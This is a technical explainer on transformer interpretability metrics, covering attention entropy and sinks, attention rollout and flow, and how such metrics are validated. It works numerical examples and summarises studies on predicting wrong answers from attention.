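# Comparing interpretability metrics for transformers: attention entropy, attention rollout, the logit lens, probing classifiers and gradient saliency

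## What the metrics read from a transformer, and how a metric is validated

The transformer is the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record every number it computes, but there are billions of these numbers and few mean anything on their own. Interpretability researchers try to make sense of them, often using a few standard tools that condense part of the computation into a form people can read. Five of the most common are attention entropy, attention rollout, the logit lens, probing classifiers and gradient saliency. The term "metric" here covers all five, although their outputs range from a single number to a distribution over tens of thousands of words.

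More recently, researchers have proposed spectral metrics, computed from the eigenvalues, singular values or eigenvectors of a matrix taken from the model, usually a matrix of attention weights. Whether these add anything depends on what the five older metrics already measure. Judging that requires knowing where in the model each metric's data comes from and what counts as evidence that the metric works.

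### One forward pass

A language model takes a text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. This computation is called the forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps in order.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers per vocabulary item. The token's row is the starting vector for its position in the text, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its negative.

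Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*, divides by the square root of the key length, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides them by their total:

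$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

The attention weights for token *i* are never negative and sum to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*.

One head's weights, written as a table with a row for each token being updated and a column for each token it draws on, form the attention matrix. Models that generate text apply a causal mask: no token may draw on a later one, so every entry to the right of the diagonal is zero. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such matrices for a single input. For a text of three tokens, two of them might be these:

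| Row | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |

The last token looks mainly at token 1 in A1 and at token 2 in A2.

The feed-forward block comes after attention and works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that usually maps it into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size, and adds the result to the residual stream.

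Modern models also normalise the vector before each block. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalisation matters to anyone who reads hidden states directly, because the blocks work on a rescaled copy rather than the raw vector.

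At the end, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final hidden state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit splits into contributions from the original embedding, every head and every feed-forward block. The split is exact only if one ignores the final normalisation, whose divisor depends on the input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats that step as a fixed rescaling for any given input, so the split can still be used.

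### Attention sinks

Large attention weights do not always mark relevant tokens. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to run models on very long texts with limited memory. When Llama-2-13B kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their content.

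Their explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, so the surplus goes to the first token, which is visible from every later position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that under a causal mask the first token receives no information from other tokens through attention, which makes it a stable place for the surplus. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

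Definitions of a sink token vary. The survey reserves the term for tokens that combine very high attention with little information. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on harmful fine-tuning, defines it as the token that receives the most attention from the others. Every attention matrix has a sink token under that definition, so the interesting quantity is the separate "sink value". This value is high in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and low in the first head of layer 1.

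Researchers also disagree about what attention sinks are for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a sink as either a null position for heads with nothing to attend to or a staging area where the model stores information for later use. If it is a null position, weight on the first token carries almost no information to the token being updated, and a metric that counts that weight as information flow is wrong. Some of that flow is real if the sink is a staging area. The paper also discusses models in which a gate on the attention output lets a head contribute nothing, which removes the reason for a null position.

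### Where each metric takes its reading

| Metric | Point of reading | Raw output | What it needs besides the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | One head's attention matrix | A number per row, usually averaged to one per head | Nothing |
| Attention rollout | The attention matrices of all layers, combined | A score per input token | A rule for merging heads and layers |
| Logit lens | The hidden state after a chosen layer | A distribution over the vocabulary | The model's own unembedding |
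| Probing classifier | The hidden state after a chosen layer | A predicted label | Labelled examples and a separately trained classifier |
| Gradient saliency | The derivative of an output score with respect to the input embeddings | A score per input token | A backward pass |

In their basic forms, attention entropy and rollout use the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Ferrando and colleagues note that this ignores the size of those vectors, so a weight of 0.6 on a tiny vector may have less effect than a weight of 0.2 on a large one. The logit lens and the probe start from the same hidden state, but the lens can return only vocabulary items, while a probe can return any property that has been labelled. Of the five metrics, only gradient saliency starts from an output and works backwards.

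An entropy of 1.2, a predicted label of "noun" and a list of likely next words have no common scale. To compare metrics, a researcher has to pick a behaviour to predict, such as a correct answer or the effect of deleting an input token, and measure how much each metric helps predict it.

### What a validation can establish

People make different claims from the same reading. A property is decodable if someone can recover it from the model's internal numbers, and causal if changing it would change the output. A metric is predictive if its value carries information about an outcome for cases that weren't used to build it.

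These do not always occur together in practice. As Barez and colleagues point out, a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still decode it. The attention sink has a causal role, since removing it wrecks the model, but it is there on nearly every input, so its presence alone cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. A metric might also predict wrong answers only because it rises with question length and hard questions tend to be long. It would then be useful for flagging likely errors but would not explain them.

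**Ablation** tests causal claims. The researcher removes an input token, or replaces the output of a head or layer with a reference value, and measures the change in the model's output. For an input token, the effect is the probability of the predicted word with the token present minus its probability with the token removed. A metric that assigns importance scores passes the test to the extent that its scores correlate with the measured effects. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating the same number of random components for comparison, since removing almost anything from a network does some harm.

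A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting one node to zero doesn't change the output, but setting both to zero fixes it at 0. Someone who ablated one node at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters.

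**Randomisation** tests whether a metric depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the resulting importance maps with the originals. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, did not, so the Guided Backpropagation maps could not have been showing anything the network had learned. The paper also compared the original maps with those from networks trained on shuffled labels.

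A random network is a more demanding baseline than chance. *The Dead Salmons* reports an experiment that used linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split hidden states into nameable features. In many settings, the standard quality scores were about as good on randomised models as on trained ones.

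The readings can still be accurate, because random layers preserve much of what is already in the input. In another *Dead Salmons* experiment, the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates before any layer had run, and about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The experiment kept the model's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them, so the difference between the real model's score and this baseline shows how much its trained layers add. Comparing the real model's score with zero would wrongly attribute the whole score to those layers.

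**Planted ground truth** lets researchers test a metric even though nobody knows what a real model is doing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models to reproduce the yes-or-no decisions of a randomly generated decision tree over ten named fields. They therefore knew which fields determined the answer and could check whether a metric pointed to them. They do not claim that the model stores anything like a tree. The test is less realistic, but a metric that fails on an easy planted rule is unlikely to do better on a messy natural one.

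**Prediction on held-out data** tests mechanism the least and is the easiest to compare across metrics. The researcher does any necessary fitting on some of the cases and scores the predictions on the rest. Zhong and colleagues combined this with the planted rules by giving each tool's output in turn to the same language-model pipeline, which had to predict the fine-tuned model's decisions on new inputs. This puts very different outputs on one scale, but the score also depends on how well the pipeline can use each output. A good score also doesn't show whether simpler information would have worked as well, which is the question of added predictive power.

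### Scoring the predictions

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a metric meant to be high on wrong answers gives two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores and the 0.6 is higher than two, so the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six wrong–right pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes comparison convenient, but it therefore can't be used to decide where to set an alarm or to predict how many false alarms to expect.

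Cohen's *d* measures the separation between two groups as the difference between their means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a metric averages 3.0 on wrong answers and 2.5 on right ones, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, then *d* is 1. The two groups still overlap considerably. If both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a *d* of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, so a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one roughly a quarter of the time.

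Both numbers are easy to inflate by searching through many candidates. With ten right and ten wrong answers and 1,024 attention heads whose readings are independent noise, the best head will typically reach an AUROC of about 0.9 by luck. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn after fitting on the others, does not prevent this if the researcher reports the head that scored best across those same tests.

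Nested cross-validation chooses settings and scores them on separate data. With 100 answers, the researcher sets aside 20 for testing. An inner round of cross-validation divides the other 80 into five groups of 16 and uses them to choose the head, the layer and any other setting. The researcher then refits the chosen configuration on all 80 and scores it once on the 20. This is done five times, so that each answer is in the outer test set exactly once, and the five outer scores are averaged. Different rounds may well choose different heads, which is a sign that the choice is unstable. Answers to the same question, or to paraphrases of it, have to stay together in every split; otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the training data, and nesting does not prevent inflated scores.

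## Attention entropy as a measure of how concentrated attention is

Each row of an attention matrix is a probability distribution over the tokens that one token can draw on. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, so researchers use it to express in one number whether a head concentrates on a few tokens or spreads its attention over many. For token *i*, the Shannon entropy of the row is

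$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 when one token receives all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln *i*, when all *i* visible tokens receive the same weight.

The three rows of the example matrix A1 have entropies of 0, 0.693 and 0.950 nats, and so do the three rows of A2, even though the last token attends mainly to token 1 in A1 and to token 2 in A2. Reordering the weights in a row doesn't change its entropy, because the formula adds the same terms in a different order, so entropy doesn't measure where the attention goes. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, and a head with low entropy might attend to a neighboring patch or a distant one. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers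 through the Training Protocol*, therefore also computed the average distance across the image between each patch and the patches it attends to.

Because the maximum depends on how many tokens are visible, many researchers divide each row's entropy by ln *i* to get a value between 0 and 1. The last row of A1 then scores 0.950/1.099, or 0.865. The first row is left out because its value would be zero divided by zero. The normalised value still depends on length. A head that always splits its attention evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693, but its normalised entropy falls from 1 at the second token to 0.10 at the thousandth.

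To get one number per head, researchers average the entropy over all rows or over the rows of the answer, or take only the last row. Many then average over heads and layers too. Averaging the entropies can give a different result from averaging the attention rows first. The last rows of A1 and A2 each have an entropy of 0.950, so the average of the entropies is 0.950. Averaging the two rows first gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), whose entropy is 1.055. The averaged row is more diffuse because the two heads focus on different tokens.

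### Separating the sink from the content

Attention sinks affect entropy in a way that is easy to misread. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, separate the effect with a short piece of algebra. Let *s* be the weight on the sink. Divide each of the other weights by 1 − *s*, so that they sum to 1, and call the results the content shares π. Each content weight is then (1 − *s*)π, and substituting this into the entropy formula gives

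$$H = -s\ln s - \sum_j (1-s)\,\pi_j \ln\big[(1-s)\,\pi_j\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the content shares sum to 1, so this becomes

$$H = \underbrace{-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{h(s)} \;+\; (1-s)\,\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_j \pi_j\ln \pi_j\Big)}_{H_{\text{content}}}$$

The term h(s) depends only on how the row divides its weight between the sink and everything else. H_content is the entropy of the division among the other tokens. If token 1 is the sink, the last rows of the two example matrices split as follows:

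| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Sink weight s | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| h(s) | 0.673 | 0.500 |
| Content shares | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| H_content | 0.693 | 0.562 |
| (1 − s) H_content | 0.277 | 0.450 |
| H | 0.950 | 0.950 |

A1 and A2 have the same total entropy, even though A1 has a strong sink and spreads its remaining attention evenly across the content tokens, while A2 has a weak sink and favours one content token three to one.

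Removing the sink can reverse which of two rows looks more concentrated. Papamichalis and Ruane give the example of the rows (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) and (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005). The first looks far more concentrated, with an entropy of 0.233 against 0.697. Without the sink, however, its weight is spread evenly over the content tokens (entropy 0.693), while the second row has nearly all its content weight on one token (entropy 0.008). In ten pretrained models, they found that the layer averages of H and H_content moved in opposite directions in 9% to 47% of the steps from one layer to the next, depending on the model. They recommend reporting *s* and H_content together.

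### Entropy collapse during training

Attention entropy became a common diagnostic partly because of work on training failures. According to Papamichalis and Ruane, Zhai and colleagues (2023) tracked the entropy of attention rows during training and linked pathologically low values to instability. A fall to such values is called entropy collapse, and the natural interpretation is that heads have become too sharply focused.

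Papamichalis and Ruane tested that interpretation on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They measured attention over the first 64 tokens of each text and followed it from the first checkpoint they used to the one with the lowest entropy.

| Model size (parameters) | Change in H | Change in h(s) | Change in (1 − s) H_content | Share of the fall not due to a fall in H_content |
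|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | −0.78 | +0.18 | −0.96 | 30% |
| 160 million | −1.55 | +0.26 | −1.81 | 53% |
| 410 million | −2.11 | +0.23 | −2.34 | 70% |
| 1 billion | −1.58 | +0.29 | −1.88 | 95% |
| 1.4 billion | −2.01 | +0.25 | −2.26 | 79% |

At 1 billion parameters, entropy fell by about 1.6 nats while H_content changed by only 0.07. Heads divided their attention to content about as evenly as before, but gave content much less attention in total. Papamichalis and Ruane attribute 95% of the fall in entropy to sink growth. At 70 million parameters they attribute 30% to it, so most of that fall came from sharper attention to content.

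The last column gives the sink's estimated share of the fall in H, calculated as 1 − (fall in H_content / fall in H). Although h(s) rises in every model, sink growth lowers H by shrinking the factor 1 − *s* that multiplies H_content. For a single row, the estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full fall in H_content, which enters H only at weight 1 − *s*.

The percentages came from an exploratory analysis done after a prediction had failed. Papamichalis and Ruane had predicted that a different measure of content concentration, based on the log ratios between weights, would stay roughly flat during the collapse. It changed by 57%, 72% and 85% in the three smallest models and by 42% in the largest, and was roughly flat (16%) only in the 1-billion-parameter model. That measure is very sensitive to weights near zero, which hardly affect entropy, so the two results are compatible. Still,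 the evidence covers one model family, and nobody has shown that the training failures Zhai and colleagues studied were mostly sink growth.

### Pruning heads with and without the sink

Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether the treatment of the sink affects the results of pruning heads. They compared heads by the distance between their average attention rows rather than by entropy, and called a head redundant if its distance to the most similar other head was small. They then removed the most redundant 20% of heads and measured perplexity, where lower is better. One of their distances was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 nats. They computed it once on full rows and once after dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights.

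| Model | Unpruned | Sink kept | Sink dropped | Two random prunings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 187 and 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 39 and 309 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 314 and 171 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 54 and 47 |

Llama-3.2-1B did far worse when the sink was kept in the comparison than when randomly chosen heads were removed. A possible reason is that its sink takes 84% of the attention on average. When two rows both put at least 80% on the sink, their divergence cannot exceed 0.14 nats, so differences in content barely affect the comparison. Pythia-1.4B, however, did very badly when the sink was dropped. Its sink weight varies much more from head to head, and those differences seem to mark heads with different functions.

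They turned this observation into a rule, based on how much the sink weight varies across heads, and fixed it before testing three more models. The rule was right on one and wrong on another, and it made no prediction for the third. So no convention is generally safe, and anyone who compares attention rows has to say which one they used.

### What the number takes for granted

The entropy of an attention row describes how its weights are distributed. Using it to describe information flow requires further assumptions, the most basic being that each weight represents the amount of information moved. This assumption can fail because entropy ignores the value vectors. If tokens 2 and 3 have the same value vector, rows of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) produce the same output, although their entropies are 0.950 and 1.055. Papamichalis and Ruane accept this objection and limit their claims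 to the row itself.

Averaging entropy over heads also assumes that heads are interchangeable. A head that puts all its weight on one token and a head that spreads its weight evenly over three have an average entropy of 0.549, but two moderately focused heads can have the same average. A head whose output barely changes the residual stream counts as much as one that the prediction depends on. In any layer after the first, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so attention to position 2 is not simply attention to the second word. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by combining the attention matrices of all layers.

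### The dispute over attention as explanation

In a well-known debate in 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights measure influence on a model's prediction. The debate concerned a design older than the transformer. In this design, a recurrent network (an LSTM) reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer uses the average to make a prediction.

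Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across their datasets for text classification, question answering and inference, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion generally agreed more closely with each other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.48–0.84. They suspected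 that the recurrent network mixes the words together before attention is applied, a problem transformers share.

They also asked whether different weights would have changed the prediction. Keeping the trained model's hidden states fixed, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and the output often barely changed even when one word had originally received a very large weight. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts they found weights close to the maximum possible distance. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When a record did indicate diabetes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

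Serrano and Smith ran a more direct ablation in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the model's decision flipped, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases, but they still considered the single-weight results tentatively favourable to attention as a measure of importance. An unchanged decision is also weak evidence against attention, since a film review with several damning words would still be classified as negative without any one of them.

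Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce such weights. A yes-or-no prediction also compresses a long text into one number, so many weightings will give the same answer. Finding another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

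They first tested whether attention mattered at all by training models with attention fixed to be uniform. On the AG News dataset, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.960 with uniform attention and 0.964 with learned attention, so results on that task cannot settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the ordinary model with different random seeds. For diabetes-negative records, the attention weights varied a good deal between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights for those records less remarkable.

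In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the weights to a simple network that looks at each word without its context. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. The pair compared the original weights with those from an adversary, a complete model trained to give the same predictions as the original with different attention.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDb (film reviews) |
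|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks, where the adversary's weights were much worse. On the anaemia task the two were equally useful, so Jain and Wallace's objection still applies there. The adversaries' weights were also less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and inference. This is consistent with the suspicion that binary classification makes alternative weights unusually easy to find.

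Attention weights in these models therefore carry some information about which words matter, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the effect of removing a word. The shuffling and uniform-attention experiments are the most relevant to entropy. Shuffling preserves entropy, so the small changes in output that Jain and Wallace saw are not evidence against entropy as a measure. Uniform attention has the highest possible entropy, and it barely reduced performance on AG News, so good predictions on that task did not require concentrated attention.

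### Predicting wrong answers

Researchers have recently tested whether entropy can predict a model's errors. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use a close relative of Shannon entropy. Their score for a row is

$$1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

which is 0.56 for the last row of both A1 and A2. The same quantity measures how easily the weights would move if the raw scores behind them changed. Their hypothesis is that training has settled the attention patterns that support well-learned facts, so patterns that would still move easily suggest a wrong answer.

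They checked the hypothesis on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions. The score fell further on the questions where the model had improved most between checkpoints than on the others. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For prediction, they averaged the score over tokens and then over all heads, without training anything. Across five models and five datasets, the average AUROC was 0.736. The best of the six other untrained scores, a different attention statistic, reached 0.685, and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.646. The results varied a lot by task, from 0.879 on mathematics problems and 0.806 on medical multiple choice to 0.693 on trivia and 0.632 on checking claims against evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, next-token entropy did better than this metric.

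Fitting a separate weight for each head raised the AUROC to 0.867 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, which is good evidence that heads are not interchangeable. On a new dataset, the fitted version did no better than the plain average. Ostmeier and colleagues also say that the plain average matches a hidden-state probe transferred to a new dataset. This claim is hard to assess because they give that probe's AUROC as 0.739 in one place but elsewhere report a loss of 0.299 from 0.868, which would leave 0.569.

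Ostmeier and colleagues do not include text length among their nine baselines, which matters because length alone can help predict whether an answer is correct. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), which tests another attention-based metric, reports that the length of the generated text gave an AUROC of 0.36 for correct answers on trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If shorter texts are counted as more likely to be correct, the AUROC becomes 0.64, not far below the 0.693 that Ostmeier and colleagues report for trivia on other models. Later tokens can spread their attention over more positions, so entropy may partly measure length. The score also includes the attention sink, so a low value can mean either focused attention or a strong sink. Researchers have also tried using sink scores by themselves to detect errors.

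Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested ordinary Shannon entropy on three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each dataset supplied true and false answers, so the models did not write their own. Aiersilan measured the entropy of the last answer token's attention, averaged over heads, in the first, middle and last layers.

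| Dataset | AUROC of entropy, best of three layers | AUROC of a linear probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA (evidence in the prompt) | 0.866–0.941 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.489–0.603 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.580–0.686 | 0.921–0.960 |
| Synthetic true and false statements | 0.639–0.774 | 0.998–1.000 |

Entropy did well only on HaluEval-QA, which Aiersilan attributes to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the evidence supports the answer. But the first layer gave the best result there in all three models, and at that layer each position holds only its own token's embedding, so the model has not yet related the answer to the evidence. The effect could come from true answers repeating a word from the evidence or, because Aiersilan did not normalise the entropy, from a difference in length between true and false answers.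 Reporting the best of three layers also inflates the results somewhat. On FEVER, which both studies used, the range of 0.580 to 0.686 is close to the 0.632 that Ostmeier and colleagues found with answers the models wrote themselves.

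## Attention rollout as a trace from the output back to the input tokens

To score the input tokens themselves, a researcher has to trace the attention weights back through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout is simpler and became more popular. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, lists rollout as one of two standard methods for transformers.

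### Multiplying the layers

Rollout starts by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, which leaves one matrix A per layer. It then has to account for the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema write the hidden states after attention as V + AV, which equals (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so they divide by 2 to make them sum to 1 again. The rollout of a model with L layers is the product of these matrices:

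$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer model has the example matrix A1 as its averaged attention in layer 1 and A2 in layer 2. Mixing each with the identity gives:

| Row | Layer 1 (from A1) | Layer 2 (from A2) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |

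In layer 2, the last token takes 0.1 of its content from position 1, 0.3 from position 2 and 0.6 from its own position. Each of those positions has its own mixture from layer 1, so the last token's rollout is

$$0.1\,(1,0,0) + 0.3\,(0.25,0.75,0) + 0.6\,(0.3,0.1,0.6) = (0.355,\ 0.285,\ 0.360)$$

Each term in this sum corresponds to a path through the network. Token 1 gets 0.1 through position 1, 0.075 through position 2 and 0.18 through position 3. Token 2 has the lowest score, even though the last token gave position 2 most of its attention in layer 2. This is because the identity matrix kept half the weight on the last token, and a quarter of what position 2 held had come from token 1.

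### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the final hidden state, which is the most that can pass without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, token 1 gets 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.65, token 2 gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40, and token 3 gets 0.60. These scores add up to more than 1 because each token's flow is computed separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. Token 1 now has the highest score, while rollout put token 3 slightly ahead.

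With more layers, several paths can share a connection, so adding up the paths would count its capacity more than once. Attention flow then needs a maximum-flow algorithm. For *n* tokens and *d* layers, Abnar and Zuidema give a running time proportional to *dn*² for rollout and *d*²*n*⁴ for flow. Their figure for rollout is right for one token's row, but multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes time proportional to *dn*³. At 1,000 tokens and 32 layers, one row of rollout takes about 32 million steps, against roughly 10¹⁵ for flow. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) reports that computing the flows for one short sentence in GPT-2 took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer.

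### What rollout leaves out

The equal split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The last token's scores in the example change as follows:

| Share given to attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.620 | 0.340 | 0.040 |
| 50% (standard) | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.360 |
| 10% | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.846 |

It is difficult to measure how much attention contributes relative to the residual stream. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites evidence that attention has much less influence than the residual stream in BERT. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) disputes that interpretation because the residual stream carries context from earlier layers, so a large residual vector doesn't show that little mixing has taken place. There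 is also no reason to expect attention's share to be the same in every layer and for every token.

Rollout also assumes that tokens mix linearly, as if a hidden state were 36% token 3 and 28.5% token 2. All the weights are positive, so contributions can only accumulate. When one layer cancels what an earlier layer added, rollout counts both steps as contributions from the same token.

Like averaged entropy, rollout omits the value vectors and weights every head equally. It also omits the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the parameters in each layer and can amplify or suppress the information attention has moved to a token.

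Finally, the rollout formula doesn't use the model's output. If an image shows a cat and a dog, rollout gives the same scores for the "cat" and "dog" predictions. In a language model, it gives the same scores for the most likely next word and for one with a probability near zero. At best, rollout shows which tokens influenced the final hidden state, but it can't show which of them favoured a particular answer.

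### The original validation

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a model that read a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They trained the model, a small transformer with six layers, eight heads and no causal mask, to 96% accuracy. Its prediction came from a special classification token added to the input, so they traced that token's attention.

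For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the scores with two other measures of importance. The first, blank-out, replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word token and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. The second is the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the tokens identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

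| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow do much better than raw attention. But on this task, raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout over all six layers, scoring 0.69 against 0.71 on the blank-out measure.

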